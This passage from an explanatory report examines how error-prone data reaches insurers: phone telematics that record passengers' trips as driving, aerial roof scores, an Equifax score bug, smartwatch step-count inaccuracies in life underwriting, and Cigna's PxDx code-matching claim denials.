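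The plaintiffs say that Arity wrote a software development kit, which is code that other companies can build into their apps. Arity and Allstate allegedly paid developers millions of dollars to include it in apps that already needed the user's location, such as Life360, which lets family members see where each other are, and Fuel Rewards, which helps users find cheap gasoline. Once a user installed one of these apps, the kit allegedly collected the phone's position, speed and motion sensor readings, along with details that identified the user. Allstate allegedly used the results to decide coverage and prices, and the defendants allegedly sold the data to other insurers.

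Even when all its sensors work perfectly, a phone can record someone else's driving as the user's, because it tracks the movement of whoever carries it, while a car's built-in sensors at least record the right car. The plaintiffs allege that the software "had no way to reliably determine whether a person was driving", and that it recorded trips as driving even when the user was a passenger in a bus, a taxi or a friend's car. They say it could even record a roller-coaster ride.

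More data would not correct this error. Suppose someone takes the bus to and from work five days a week and drives to and from a supermarket twice a week. If the software counts every trip as driving, ten of the fourteen weekly trips, or 71%, reflect the bus driver's driving. After a year the record is much longer, but the share is the same. The error also affects some people more than others, since someone who drives everywhere alone has no misclassified trips.

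Phone use could make the record worse. According to the complaint, the kit recorded whether the user was holding the phone, along with events such as distracted driving. A passenger reading messages in a taxi could therefore look like a distracted driver. The ruling gives no test results showing how often this happened or whether Arity later removed some passenger trips.

These plaintiffs have less evidence about their own data than the plaintiffs in the GM case, several of whom had read their own reports and found mistakes. Allstate and Arity argued that the complaint described hypothetical situations and did not show that anyone had disclosed these plaintiffs' data or used it to price their insurance. They also said that users had agreed to the collection in the apps' terms. The court declined to consider those terms yet, partly because the parties dispute which versions applied and who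 had accepted them. The court found it plausible that a company that pays to install such software would use it to collect data and try to earn the money back.

### What the courts said about accuracy

Both groups of plaintiffs rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that requires consumer reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" in their reports. The law does not generally require an agency to get a customer's permission before giving an insurer a report for underwriting. Because the plaintiffs themselves say that Arity is a consumer reporting agency, the Illinois court dismissed state-law claims that Arity needed consent to pass on the information. The accuracy requirement is therefore one of the main federal protections for a customer when a data company gives an insurer a report.

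The Georgia court allowed most of the accuracy claims against LexisNexis and Verisk to continue. The companies had compared their reports with credit reports, which may list an unpaid bill without explaining why it went unpaid. The court rejected the comparison because a bill is either overdue or not, whereas the companies have no shared standard for bad driving. The court said they do not have to ask every driver for an explanation, but they must take steps to ensure that recipients understand what a report's contents mean.

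On procedures, the court applied the rule that a data company may generally rely on its supplier unless it has reason to believe the information is unreliable, such as a warning about possible errors. This rule could reward a company for not checking its data, but the court limited that risk by saying that reasonable procedures should have alerted LexisNexis to the problems. It pointed to the negative event counts and to a plaintiff who had disputed the wrong name and Social Security number in his report.

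The plaintiffs also had to connect the errors to a loss. At this stage, it was enough that the inaccurate information could plausibly have been a substantial factor in a price increase. Because insurers use many factors to set a price, the court did not require the plaintiffs to rule out every other explanation. It dismissed the accuracy claims of nine plaintiffs who had not alleged a premium increase or other adverse action.

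The court held that LexisNexis and Verisk could not have committed a willful violation by leaving out the circumstances of an event, because the question was new and earlier decisions on credit reports had not required context. The ruling is important because a person harmed by a negligent violation can recover only actual losses, while a willful violation can also lead to fixed statutory damages and punitive damages. Claims of willful violation can continue where the report contained false information or attributed another person's driving to the plaintiff.

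The Illinois court reached a similar result on attribution. It explained that a technically correct report can still be legally inaccurate if it is misleading enough to affect a decision. A report that presents a passenger's trip as that person's driving meets this test, and the court said it was not difficult to see how such a report could influence a car insurer. The court let the whole accuracy claim proceed, including the allegation that Arity knew its data were deficient.

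The same ruling shows how hard it can be to recover money once an error has affected a price. In many states, insurers must file their rates with a regulator for approval. Under the filed rate doctrine, courts treat an approved rate as reasonable and will not hear a claim that it was too high. The plaintiffs said they were challenging the misuse of their data, not the rates, but the court considered this a difference in wording. It barred overcharge claims under the laws of thirteen states, though claims there can continue if the law provides statutory damages that do not depend on the size of the overcharge. This holding did not cover the federal accuracy claim.

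### Stopping the data and calling it back

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, brought its own case against GM. When it announced a proposed settlement, the FTC said GM had collected some drivers' locations as often as every three seconds, and that insurers had used reports based on GM's data to set rates and deny insurance. The FTC issued its final order in January 2026. GM neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

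The FTC's order *In the Matter of General Motors LLC* bars GM from disclosing drivers' location or behavior data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. GM must get a customer's explicit consent before it collects or uses such data, with some exceptions, such as emergencies, and a general privacy policy does not count as consent. GM also had 180 days to delete most of the older data, unless a customer agreed to let GM keep it.

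The order does less about the copies that GM had already sold. GM must ask the companies that received the data to delete them, and it may not sell or disclose anything more to a company until that company confirms that it received the request, which doesn't show that it deleted the data. Deleting a trip record also doesn't change a premium that an insurer has already calculated from it. The insurer would have to find the customers whose scores used the data and price their policies again.

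According to Smalley, the attorneys general say that GM wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that they were not enrolled in Smart Driver and that it was therefore not monitoring them. GM later removed them from the program without telling them about the mistake. The data it had already collected allegedly remained with data companies and insurers. If so, GM corrected only its own enrollment records, and the customers had no reason to ask about the data others still held.

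GM settled with the states for $220 million on October 29, 2026, after a separate $12.75 million settlement with California in May. GM said the agreement concerned a product it had ended in 2024 and reinforced steps it had already taken to strengthen privacy. None of the $220 million goes to drivers, as Levine (2026) explains in *GM's $220M Driving Data Deal*. Any payment to them would have to come from the private class action, which is still pending. A similar suit by Texas is also pending.

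### Whether driving scores predict losses

A score can be useful to an insurer even if it is unfair to some drivers. Verbelen, Antonio and Claeskens (2018), in *Unravelling the predictive power of telematics data in car insurance pricing*, studied young drivers in Belgium whose policies came with a tracking device in the car. Data on how much, when and where they drove improved predictions of their claims. With those data in the model, a driver's sex no longer helped to predict claims, so the telematics data also replaced a cruder way of sorting drivers.

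This is good evidence that driving data can predict losses, but it comes from customers who chose a tracked policy and from devices fixed in their cars. It does not test the scores from Verisk, LexisNexis or Arity. A phone-based score might predict less well if it included many trips the customer took as a passenger. It might still be useful on average, because most car owners probably drive on most of their trips.

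An insurer could therefore make money with a score that is badly wrong for a minority of its customers. If it overcharges a bus commuter by $300 and undercharges a reckless driver by the same amount, its total premium income is unchanged. Tests on the whole group would show some loss of accuracy but would not identify the commuter. To find her, the insurer would have to know which customers often travel as passengers and test the score on them separately.

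### From an aerial photograph to a non-renewal

Roof scores start with pictures taken from airplanes, satellites or drones, which a data company stores with their dates and coordinates. When an insurer submits an address, software finds the outline of the matching building. An image model then examines that part of the picture for signs such as missing shingles, patches, tarpaulins, stains and overhanging branches, and turns what it finds into a condition score. The insurer applies its own rule to the score. It might renew policies on roofs with good scores, send an inspector to those with middling ones and decline to renew the rest. The homeowner receives a letter about the condition of the roof, often without the picture.

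State insurance regulators have warned of errors at several points in this process. The picture may be old, so a homeowner who replaces her roof in June could lose her policy in September because of a photograph from March. The software may match the address with the wrong building, such as a neighbor's house or a detached garage. Or the model may classify dark patches on a sound roof as damage when they are only algae, shade or wet leaves.

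Each of these errors needs a different remedy. A newer photograph would solve the problem of the replaced roof, but if the software has confused two buildings, it will fetch a newer photograph of the wrong one. Running a second image model on the same picture would not help in either case, because the picture shows the wrong roof. A second model might help with discoloration, but two models trained on similar pictures could easily make the same mistake. An on-site inspection could catch all three errors if the inspector goes to the right address.

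As with fraud flags, many roof flags could be wrong even with a fairly good model. Suppose, using invented rates, that 5% of 100,000 insured roofs are in poor condition, and that the model flags 90% of those and 5% of the sound ones. It would flag 4,500 poor roofs and 4,750 sound ones. An insurer could use these flags to choose which roofs to inspect, since inspecting all 9,250 would avoid more than 90% of the inspections needed to check every house. But it would be wrong to treat a flag as proof, because more than half of the flagged roofs would be sound.

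In April 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a homeowner in northern California lost her policy because of aerial photographs of her roof, which her insurer would not let her see. The insurer told her the roof had reached the end of its life. She paid for an independent inspection, which concluded the roof would last another ten years, but the insurer would not reconsider. Without seeing the photographs, she could not check whether they were recent or even showed her house. The inspection does not prove the insurer was wrong, since assessors can disagree about an aging roof and an insurer may refuse risks that an inspector finds acceptable.

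Another customer, Albert Fox Cahn, did learn why his insurer objected. Cahn, a lawyer who campaigns against surveillance, wrote in *Business Insider* later that year that Travelers had moved to end his home policy because aerial images showed moss on his roof. Moss is harder to judge than a stain because it can hold moisture and damage shingles over time, but a homeowner can often have it removed for much less than the price of a new roof. A score that combines moss with missing shingles does not show whether a roof needs cleaning or rebuilding.

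State insurance regulators have responded mainly with bulletins explaining how they expect companies to apply existing law. The details vary by state, but regulators generally accept aerial images and expect insurers to verify that an image is recent, shows the right property, and shows real damage rather than discoloration. They also call for homeowners to have a chance to contest the finding or repair the roof before they lose coverage. The chance to repair is useful only if the insurer's letter names the defect, because "unacceptable roof condition" does not tell a homeowner whether the roof needs cleaning or repair.

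Insurers and imagery companies argue that the pictures let them check far more houses than they could afford to visit, and find hazards before they lead to claims. For obvious physical reasons, a visibly damaged roof should be more likely to leak or to fail in a storm. Imagery companies have published studies linking their scores to claims, though they also sell the scores.

Aerial pictures can also correct errors from elsewhere in the chain. Keller's insurer believes her roof dates from 2008 because her broker typed the wrong year. Photographs from 2017 and 2019 would show different roofs, and a program that compared them could have flagged the date before the insurer added the hail exclusion. Like the building permit, the pictures are independent of the application. To use them this way, though, the insurer would have to look for evidence in the customer's favor as well as for reasons to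 drop her.

### One coding error at a credit bureau

Keller's wrong roof year affects one customer, but a fault inside a data company can affect everyone whose score it calculates while the fault lasts. Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, had such a fault for about three weeks in March and April 2022. A coding error on an older server system caused its software to miscalculate some inputs to credit scores, such as the age of a person's oldest account or the number of recent credit applications. The underlying credit reports remained correct, so consumers could not have found the error by checking their reports.

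A proposed $100 million settlement of the resulting litigation covers about four million people. The effect on many of them was probably small. Equifax said in August 2022 that fewer than 300,000 consumers' scores had changed by 25 points or more, and that only a small number of consumers might have received a different credit decision. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that scores had moved in both directions. Some applicants would therefore have looked safer than they were and others riskier, so the average score could have stayed nearly normal even as individual applicants crossed a lender's cutoff.

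Because the fault was in one supplier's code, someone turned down by one lender could have been given the same wrong score at the next, as in the simulated job market with shared résumé models.

It is unclear whether the wrong scores reached any insurers. The *Journal* reported that they went to banks and other lenders for decisions on mortgages, car loans and credit cards. Most states let insurers use credit information to price home and car policies, but insurers usually buy separate insurance scores, which use different formulas. The error would have affected those scores only if they drew on the same miscalculated inputs.

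Equifax fixed the code in early April and, according to the *Journal*, began telling lenders about the errors in May. By then the lenders had acted on the scores. To correct those decisions, each lender would have had to identify the applications from those three weeks, obtain new scores and reconsider the people it had refused or charged more. An insurer that bought a faulty driving or roof score would face the same work, and could do it only if it had recorded which score it used for each customer.

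## Wearable data in life and health insurance

Life insurers price a policy largely on the chance that the applicant will die while it is in force. To estimate that chance, they have traditionally asked for blood and urine samples, a physical exam and a report from the applicant's doctor. Many now replace some of these with data they can get quickly, such as prescription histories, a practice called accelerated underwriting. A smartwatch could add months of activity data, but several layers of software process those data before they affect the price.

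The chain starts in the watch, where an accelerometer measures movement and the manufacturer's software classifies some movements as steps. A second sensor shines light, usually green, into the skin and measures how much is reflected, which changes as blood pulses through the vessels. Software turns that signal into a heart rate, which can help estimate sleep. An analytics company may then combine these estimates with age, smoking and medical history into a mortality score, which estimates the risk of death. The insurer uses the score to set a price. In a rewards program, the insurer gives points for activity without using the score.

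Most manufacturers don't disclose how their software processes the movement data, according to *Wearable technology for mobility measurement in orthopedics and traumatology* (2025), which compared step counters in patients with leg injuries. An insurer that receives a daily step total without an error range can't tell how uncertain the total is, and the same problem arises with a diagnosis code.

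### Steps as a predictor of death

Munich Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), and the British analytics firm Klarity tested whether wearable data predict deaths. Munich Re's *Next-gen data sources in life underwriting*, a series of papers that began in 2025, uses the UK Biobank, a research database of 502,369 volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010. To imitate a pool of insurance customers, Munich Re removed people with serious illnesses, people whose weight, blood pressure or blood tests were outside insurable limits, and people from the most deprived 15% of areas. Of those who remained, 58,631 had worn a wrist accelerometer for at least seven days, and 837 of them died during follow-up, which ran through 2022.

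People who took fewer than 5,000 steps a day had more than four times the mortality of those who took 15,000 or more. Most of the difference was between people who took fewer than 5,000 steps and those who took about 7,000. Smokers who took at least 7,000 steps had lower mortality than nonsmokers who took fewer than 5,000. Obese people who took at least 7,000 steps had 40% lower mortality than people of normal weight who took fewer than 5,000.

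Klarity also built models to see whether step counts could replace laboratory tests. One used demographic data, medical history and test results, and another used step counts instead of the test results. Munich Re used each model to sort people into five risk classes. In the best class, relative mortality was 56.4% with the step model and 75.6% with the laboratory model, so the step model was better at finding the healthiest people, though the laboratory model was better at finding the most impaired. The two models put only 57% of people in the same class, and more people moved to a worse class than to a better one when steps replaced the tests.

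These results show that step counts help to predict death, but not that walking more would prevent it. Munich Re describes the benefit of going from below 5,000 steps a day to 7,000, but the study compared different people and did not follow anyone who made that change. An undiagnosed illness may make someone walk less. Excluding people with known diseases reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

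The volunteers were also unusual. Biobank participants died at about half the rate of the UK population, and Munich Re found that those who agreed to provide activity data had lower mortality than those who did not. The company warns that if everyone in a program shared data, a smaller proportion might be very active. Few participants were under 40 when they joined, though many people buy life insurance before that age. Participants also had nothing to gain from a high step count.

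An earlier Munich Re study, *Stratifying Mortality Risk Using Physical Activity as Measured by Wearable Sensors* (2018), also found that steps were the second most important predictor after age. It used data on 14,192 Americans, 4,909 of whom died, and participants wore research devices on the hip. The study also suggested different step thresholds for men and women, because the largest differences in mortality occurred at different activity levels for each sex.

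The evidence for sleep and heart rate is less direct. In the second Biobank paper, Munich Re found the lowest mortality among people who slept seven hours, and nearly 50% higher mortality at a resting heart rate of 80–89 beats per minute than at 60–69. But participants reported their own sleep, and researchers measured heart rate at an assessment. The paper recommends wearables as a convenient source of both measurements, but it includes no test of wearable readings for either.

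### How far the readings are off

Özel, Yakşi and colleagues (2026), in *Why your smartwatch may be misleading your doctor*, asked 42 adults aged 51 to 80 to walk under different conditions while wearing an Apple Watch Series 8. A physiotherapist counted their steps.

| Condition | Average error in the watch's step count |
|---|---|
| Treadmill at 1.6 km/h | −16.3% |
| Treadmill at 3.2 km/h | −0.1% |
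| Treadmill at 4.8 km/h | −6.9% |
| Six-minute walk, no aid | +1.9% |
| Six-minute walk with a forearm crutch | −9.5% |
| Six-minute walk with a rolling walker | −36.4% |

The errors at 1.6 km/h and with the crutch and walker were statistically significant. A wrist sensor relies on arm movement, and someone pushing a walker keeps both hands on the frame. Averages understate the problem for some users. With the walker, the watch recorded from 0 to 800 steps in six minutes, while the true counts ranged from 426 to 746. All participants could walk independently and wore a soft knee sleeve to imitate a stiff joint, so people who need a walker every day may get different results.

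A pedometer worn at the waist was off by only 4.3% when people used a walker, but it missed 44.8% of steps at the slowest treadmill speed. An insurer therefore could not fix step-count errors for everyone by switching to another device.

Walking speed seems to affect step-count accuracy more than age does. *Wearable technology for mobility measurement* found that wrist devices often recorded no steps for slow-walking patients, and that age made only a slight difference. *Step Count Accuracy of the Life Plus Connected Watch* (2025) found slightly lower accuracy in people with heart or artery disease, who more often held on to the treadmill's side bars. The healthy group was also much younger, which makes the two groups difficult to compare.

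Research on whether skin tone affects the accuracy of wearable heart rate readings has produced mixed results. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs some of the green light that wrist sensors use. *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (Hung, Serwa and colleagues, 2025) compared a Fitbit with a chest strap in 25 young adults. At rest, the average error was between 2 and 3 beats per minute in every group. During hard exercise, it was 3.5 beats per minute for people with light skin, 14.9 for medium and 16.5 for dark. The groups had only eight or nine people each, and all eight people with light skin were women, compared with three of the nine with dark skin.

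Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, measured skin color with an instrument rather than by eye. Among 28 people, darker skin did not predict larger heart-rate errors on the Apple or Garmin watch, and it added only about one beat per minute to the error on a third device. But people with dark skin, who made up 36% of the group, accounted for 85% of the third device's missing readings and, after excluding sessions that failed to record, half of the Apple's. They also accounted for more than half of the extreme errors on every device, and the researchers removed those errors before calculating the averages. An insurer that checked only average accuracy could miss both problems.

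Body size may also affect heart rate accuracy. In *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones*, Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026) tested four watches on 58 people. They found a wider spread of errors among people with a higher body mass index and among those with the darkest skin in the sample, although the latter group had only four people.

Such small samples are a weakness of the field. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 reviews of wearables and found that accuracy varied substantially between devices, populations and settings. Heart rate had stronger support than most other measurements. Only three of the reviews reported the race of any participants.

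### An applicant just above the threshold

Suppose Ruth Keller applies for life insurance and shares a year of data from her watch with the insurer. She averages 7,300 steps a day, but her watch undercounts by 8%. That error is between the average errors that Özel and colleagues measured for walking on a treadmill at 4.8 km/h and for walking with a crutch. The insurer therefore receives an average of 7,300 × 0.92 = 6,716 steps. If it requires 7,000, she fails even though she walks enough to qualify.

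With the same undercount, everyone whose true average is between 7,000 and about 7,600 would fail. As with the bus commuter's trips, another year of data wouldn't help, because averaging over more days doesn't reduce an 8% undercount. Someone whose watch missed 36.4% of steps because they used a rolling walker would have to take about 11,000 steps to get credit for 7,000.

The Biobank results do not justify treating Keller differently at 6,716 steps than at 7,000. The study's striking comparisons are between people with at least 7,000 steps and people with fewer than 5,000, so they leave out everyone in between. Mortality fell gradually as steps increased, but a sharp cutoff turns a small difference in the reading into a different decision.

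The number 7,000 also depends on the device used to measure it. If the study's accelerometers undercounted by the same 8% as Keller's watch, the two errors would cancel, and her 6,716 would be comparable with the study's figures. The insurer would have to measure the difference between her watch and the research device, because that difference is the error that matters for the prediction.

How much the error harms Keller depends on the next step. Munich Re suggests using step counts to sort applicants at the start, so that some could skip laboratory tests. If Keller fails that check and her blood tests are good, she may lose only time. If the insurer instead uses the threshold to set her premium, later steps are unlikely to reveal the mistake, because 6,716 is a believable number.

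### Missing days, borrowed watches and software updates

A day without data can mean that someone stayed in bed, left the watch on its charger or had a reading that the software rejected. If Keller's watch were accurate but she forgot to wear it one day in ten, counting those days as zero would lower her average from 7,300 to 6,570. Leaving them out would be fairer to her, but it would overstate the average of someone who wears a watch only on long walks.

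Data can also arrive too late. Manulife, a Canadian insurer that rewards exercise, has told members that workouts may take a few days to arrive from device companies, and that it must award the points by Saturday of the following week. A customer can therefore lose points for exercise that the watch recorded correctly because of a connection problem between two companies.

If heart-rate readings fail more often on dark skin, as Mulholland and colleagues found for two of their three devices, a rule that treats missing readings as a sign of higher risk could disadvantage Black applicants without using race as an input.

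Sharing a watch creates the opposite error. If an applicant lends it to a more active relative, the sensor accurately counts the wrong person's steps, much as a phone can record a bus ride as its owner's driving. Munich Re mentions misrepresentation as a risk but doesn't estimate how common it is.

Applicants can also become more active for a short time without faking any data. Suppose someone usually takes 4,500 steps a day but takes 9,000 during a two-week application period. The count is correct, but it is a poor guide to how active they will be over the next twenty years. Munich Re recommends checking that activity reflects a lasting habit. Its own data covered as little as a week per person, but those people were volunteers with no premium at stake.

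Software updates can change a device's readings while the customer's behavior stays the same. During Mulholland and colleagues' study, Garmin issued three updates and another manufacturer issued two, and users could not refuse them. The researchers did not expect the updates to affect their results. But if an update corrected Keller's 8% undercount, her recorded average would rise from 6,716 to 7,300 steps, and she would pass the threshold without walking more. To detect this, an insurer would need to store the device model and software version with each reading.

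New hardware raises the same difficulty. Three of the studies above tested the Apple Watch Series 8, but the US life insurer John Hancock now offers the Series 11. The newer watch may be more accurate, but an insurer would have to test it before assuming that the old error rates still apply or that the errors are gone.

### Rewards after purchase

Insurers already use wearable data, mostly to reward policyholders. John Hancock, which Manulife owns, includes the Vitality program with all its life insurance. The free version offers discounts and small rewards. John Hancock advertises that the paid version, Vitality PLUS, can save customers up to 25% on premiums compared with the same policy without it.

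Members earn points for exercise, health checks and other activities, and their yearly total determines a status such as Silver or Gold. John Hancock adds credits to the policy according to that status, which can lower the premium or increase the policy's cash value. An outside company runs the program and shares data with the insurer with the member's permission. John Hancock's *Authorization to Share Information and Consent to Electronic Record Delivery and Communications* requires anyone taking part to accept that company's terms.

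These rewards come after the decision to accept the customer. On a web page from 2025, John Hancock promised never to use Vitality data to change a customer's risk class after issuing the policy. It also promised not to use the data as the sole basis for refusing to reinstate a lapsed policy, so it could still use them as one reason among several. On the same page, the company reported that 89% of members had saved on premiums. That figure counted anyone who had reached Silver at least once and excluded policies that had ended, so it doesn't show how much a typical member saves.

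Errors in a rewards program can still affect what a customer pays. Manulife's Canadian version gives 10 points for a day with 5,000 to 9,999 steps, 20 for 10,000 to 14,999 and 30 for 15,000 or more. Keller's undercount would make no difference, because 6,716 and 7,300 steps both earn 10 points. But an undercount could lower the status of a member who walks 10,400 steps every day and earns no other points. With an accurate watch, she gets 7,300 points a year and reaches Gold, which requires 7,000. If her watch undercounts by 8%, it records 9,568 steps a day, so she gets 3,650 points and reaches only Silver. On some of Manulife's policies, that status affects the cost of insurance.

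The program offers other ways to earn those points, including exercising for 30 minutes at 60% of maximum heart rate. This helps cyclists and swimmers, whose exercise produces few steps, but their points then depend on heart rate readings, which can be wrong. John Hancock also lowers the step targets for its discounted Apple Watch for members aged 71 and older, but this doesn't help a 55-year-old who uses a walker.

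Health insurers run similar programs. *Health Insurance Is Copying Auto Telematics, and Health Has a Harder Problem* (Budhraja, 2026) describes a UnitedHealthcare program that pays up to $1,000 a year for meeting goals such as 5,000 daily steps and 14 nights of tracked sleep. Budhraja works for Sahha, which supplies activity data to such programs and so has a commercial interest in how insurers design them.

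### Legal limits on pricing health

Federal law bars insurers from pricing comprehensive individual health coverage by health, so they can't price it by step count either. As Budhraja explains, prices may vary only by age, location, tobacco use, plan category and whether the plan covers a family. Wellness programs may tie rewards to health outcomes, but federal law generally caps those rewards at 30% of the total cost of coverage, or 50% for programs aimed at tobacco. On coverage that costs $9,000 a year, the 30% cap is $2,700. A person who misses a reward of that size because of a faulty reading loses as much as she would from a large price increase.

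The rules on collecting the data are less clear. The U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission set its own limits on the rewards an employer's program could offer for health information, but a court struck them down, effective 2019. Since then, the disability and genetic-information laws have required only that participation be voluntary, with no fixed limit on the reward.

Life insurers, by contrast, may consider an applicant's health when they accept and price a policy. New York's insurance regulator requires those that use outside data to show that the data are actuarially justified and do not stand in for a protected characteristic such as race. The uneven gaps in heart-rate data would be relevant to that test. However, Munich Re reported in 2025 that, according to surveys of accelerated underwriting, insurers were assessing wearable data but were not yet ready to adopt them. Budhraja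 wrote in September 2026 that life insurers' programs still gave rewards and were not used to set rates.

Apple also has a private rule that an app may use health data for a benefit such as a lower premium only if the company providing the benefit submits the app and doesn't share the data with a third party. Budhraja concludes that an insurer must collect iPhone health data through its own app instead of receiving it from a vendor. That would remove one handoff, but the insurer would still depend on the watch's estimate.

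Neither Munich Re's papers nor Budhraja's review describes a lawsuit or a regulator's finding against an insurer for underwriting with wearable data. They include evidence on errors and rules, but none of it links a faulty reading to a particular customer's premium.

### Who would gain from wider use

Supporters argue that activity data could help people whom insurers now refuse or overcharge. In the Biobank data, people outside the insurable group who took at least 10,000 steps had slightly lower mortality than insurable people who took fewer than 5,000. Some of these more active people might be good customers despite a medical history that now disqualifies them. The Society of Actuaries (2019) published a similar argument about healthy people who don't want medical tests and would otherwise pay more for a policy that doesn't require them.

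Insurers could also give some credit to applicants who cannot walk far and never reach 7,000 steps by measuring their light activity, such as housework or slow walking. Among Biobank participants aged 60 and over, those with at least four hours of light activity a day had half the mortality of those with less than three.

The evidence that the programs also make people healthier is weaker. Budhraja cites a RAND Europe study of 422,643 Vitality members in three countries, in which those who took up an Apple Watch offer had 34% more days of tracked activity. But these members chose the offer, and a person who wears a watch more often will have more tracked days even without exercising more. Randomized trials of workplace wellness programs at BJ's Wholesale and the University of Illinois found no effect on medical spending over two to three years.

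Wearable ownership is also uneven. About 46% of US adults own a wearable, according to figures that Budhraja cites, and owners tend to be younger, wealthier and healthier than non-owners. Munich Re acknowledges that using activity data could disadvantage people whose circumstances leave them no time to exercise. Insurance Journal noted in its report on the study that the data could limit access for some people and expand it for others.

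An insurer could promise to use step data only to lower prices, but people who don't share data might still pay more. Suppose it has 50 active customers with expected claims of $400 a year each and 50 inactive ones with expected claims of $800. Ignoring expenses and profit, it charges everyone $600. Then 30 of the active customers share their data and get a price of $400. The expected claims of the remaining 70 average $686, so the insurer must raise their price to that amount to cover its costs. An active customer without a watch would then pay $86 more than before, although her risk had not changed.

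## Cigna's claim screening and State Farm's fraud checks

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, checks some medical claims against a list instead of scoring them. The list, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), pairs tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which Cigna covers them. Much of what the public knows about it comes from a 2023 investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum, based on internal records and interviews with former Cigna executives and doctors. Cigna called their reporting "biased and incomplete".

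### From a billing code to a denial letter

PxDx applies after the patient has had the test or treatment. The doctor's office sends Cigna a claim with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis, and software checks whether the list contains that pair. If it does, Cigna pays automatically. If it doesn't, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees say the directors sign these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. The patient then gets a letter, with the director's signature, saying the service was not medically necessary.

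Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them, but it declined to answer further questions.

The list made it worthwhile to deny cheap claims. Normally, a nurse screens a claim and a medical director reviews it. Former executives said that processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars. Alan Muney, who led the team that developed PxDx, said it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay many small bills.

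In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a type of nerve test that cost a few hundred dollars. In a presentation that year, officials estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. They acknowledged that the denials would create "a negative customer experience", and Cigna added the test. Having a nurse and a doctor review each claim in the usual way would have caught some mistakes, but the reviews could have cost more than the denials saved.

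### About 100 hours for 300,000 denials

According to the internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At that average, the medical director with the most denials, 121,000, would have needed about 40 hours. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 72 doctors working full-time for two months.

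Few of the reviews could have been much longer than the average. Two-minute reviews of just 1% of the claims, or 3,000 claims, would have taken the entire 100 hours.

The figures don't show how many of the denials were wrong. A doctor who studied a file for an hour might still agree with the list. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the software approved, and nobody has published a review of a random sample of the denials. Few patients would have appealed. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, or 15,000 of the 300,000. Patients who later sued Cigna said roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal denied claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. That rate would mean 600 appeals.

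If the former employees are right, the medical director's signature, like the second fraud screen that copies the first, adds no new information to the decision about the patient.

### How a wrong code becomes a medical judgment

Suppose Ruth Keller sees her doctor about bone pain and has a blood test for vitamin D. The insurer's list of accepted reasons for the test includes bone pain but not a routine checkup. A clerk at the clinic enters the code for a checkup by mistake, and because that code is valid, the claim passes any format check. The software finds no match on the list and a medical director signs the denial, so the clerk's error reaches Keller as a doctor's opinion that her test was not medically necessary. The doctor's notes mention the bone pain and would have exposed the mistake, but nobody at the insurer opened them. Keller may now ask her doctor to write a letter defending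 the test, when the clinic only needs to resubmit the claim with the right code.

Keller would have some chance of finding the error. Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, told a federal court that after every PxDx denial the patient and the provider receive a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy that Cigna applied. Someone at the clinic could spot the wrong code in that letter more easily than Keller could.

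A missing code can be easier to correct than a wrong one. Amanda Bredlow, who joined a lawsuit over PxDx, had a claim denied because the procedure code was "missing or invalid". That explanation gives a patient reason to check with the billing office. Cigna says her claim did not go through PxDx.

A correctly coded claim can also be denied if the list omits a good reason for the test. In the fall of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid. ProPublica reported no coding mistake in his case.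 The second doctor did consult the records, so reading the file more closely doesn't guarantee a better decision if the reviewer applies a bad criterion.

### Whether PxDx is an algorithm

Cigna has publicly described PxDx as a simple, industry-standard tool that matches codes without using AI. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company has a good case that PxDx isn't AI. As both Cigna and its critics describe it, PxDx is a fixed rule, like the hail exclusion on old roofs, and nobody has shown that it learns from past claims. But "algorithm" ordinarily covers any set of steps a computer follows, including looking up a pair of codes. Whichever term is used, a wrong diagnosis code would lead to the same denial.

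The term "industry-standard" also has support. Muney said his group had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, and insurance executives told ProPublica that versions of it existed throughout the industry. Medicare and Medicaid also automatically stop payment on wrongly coded claims, but their system does not reject claims on medical grounds. That difference would matter a great deal in Keller's case, because the clinic would know what to fix if a claim were rejected for bad coding.

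Cigna says it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna also told reporters in 2023 that only a small subset of services goes through the system. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, called it "a system built to deny claims", because Cigna had paid such claims before. Both accounts could be accurate for different services. A list speeds up payment where employees used to check each claim by hand, but it could only add denials for the nerve test, which Cigna had always paid for.

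The company also stresses that PxDx never prevents care, because the patient has already received it. That is true of the billed service, but a patient who had to pay for one test may hesitate to have another.

### What the patients could and could not prove

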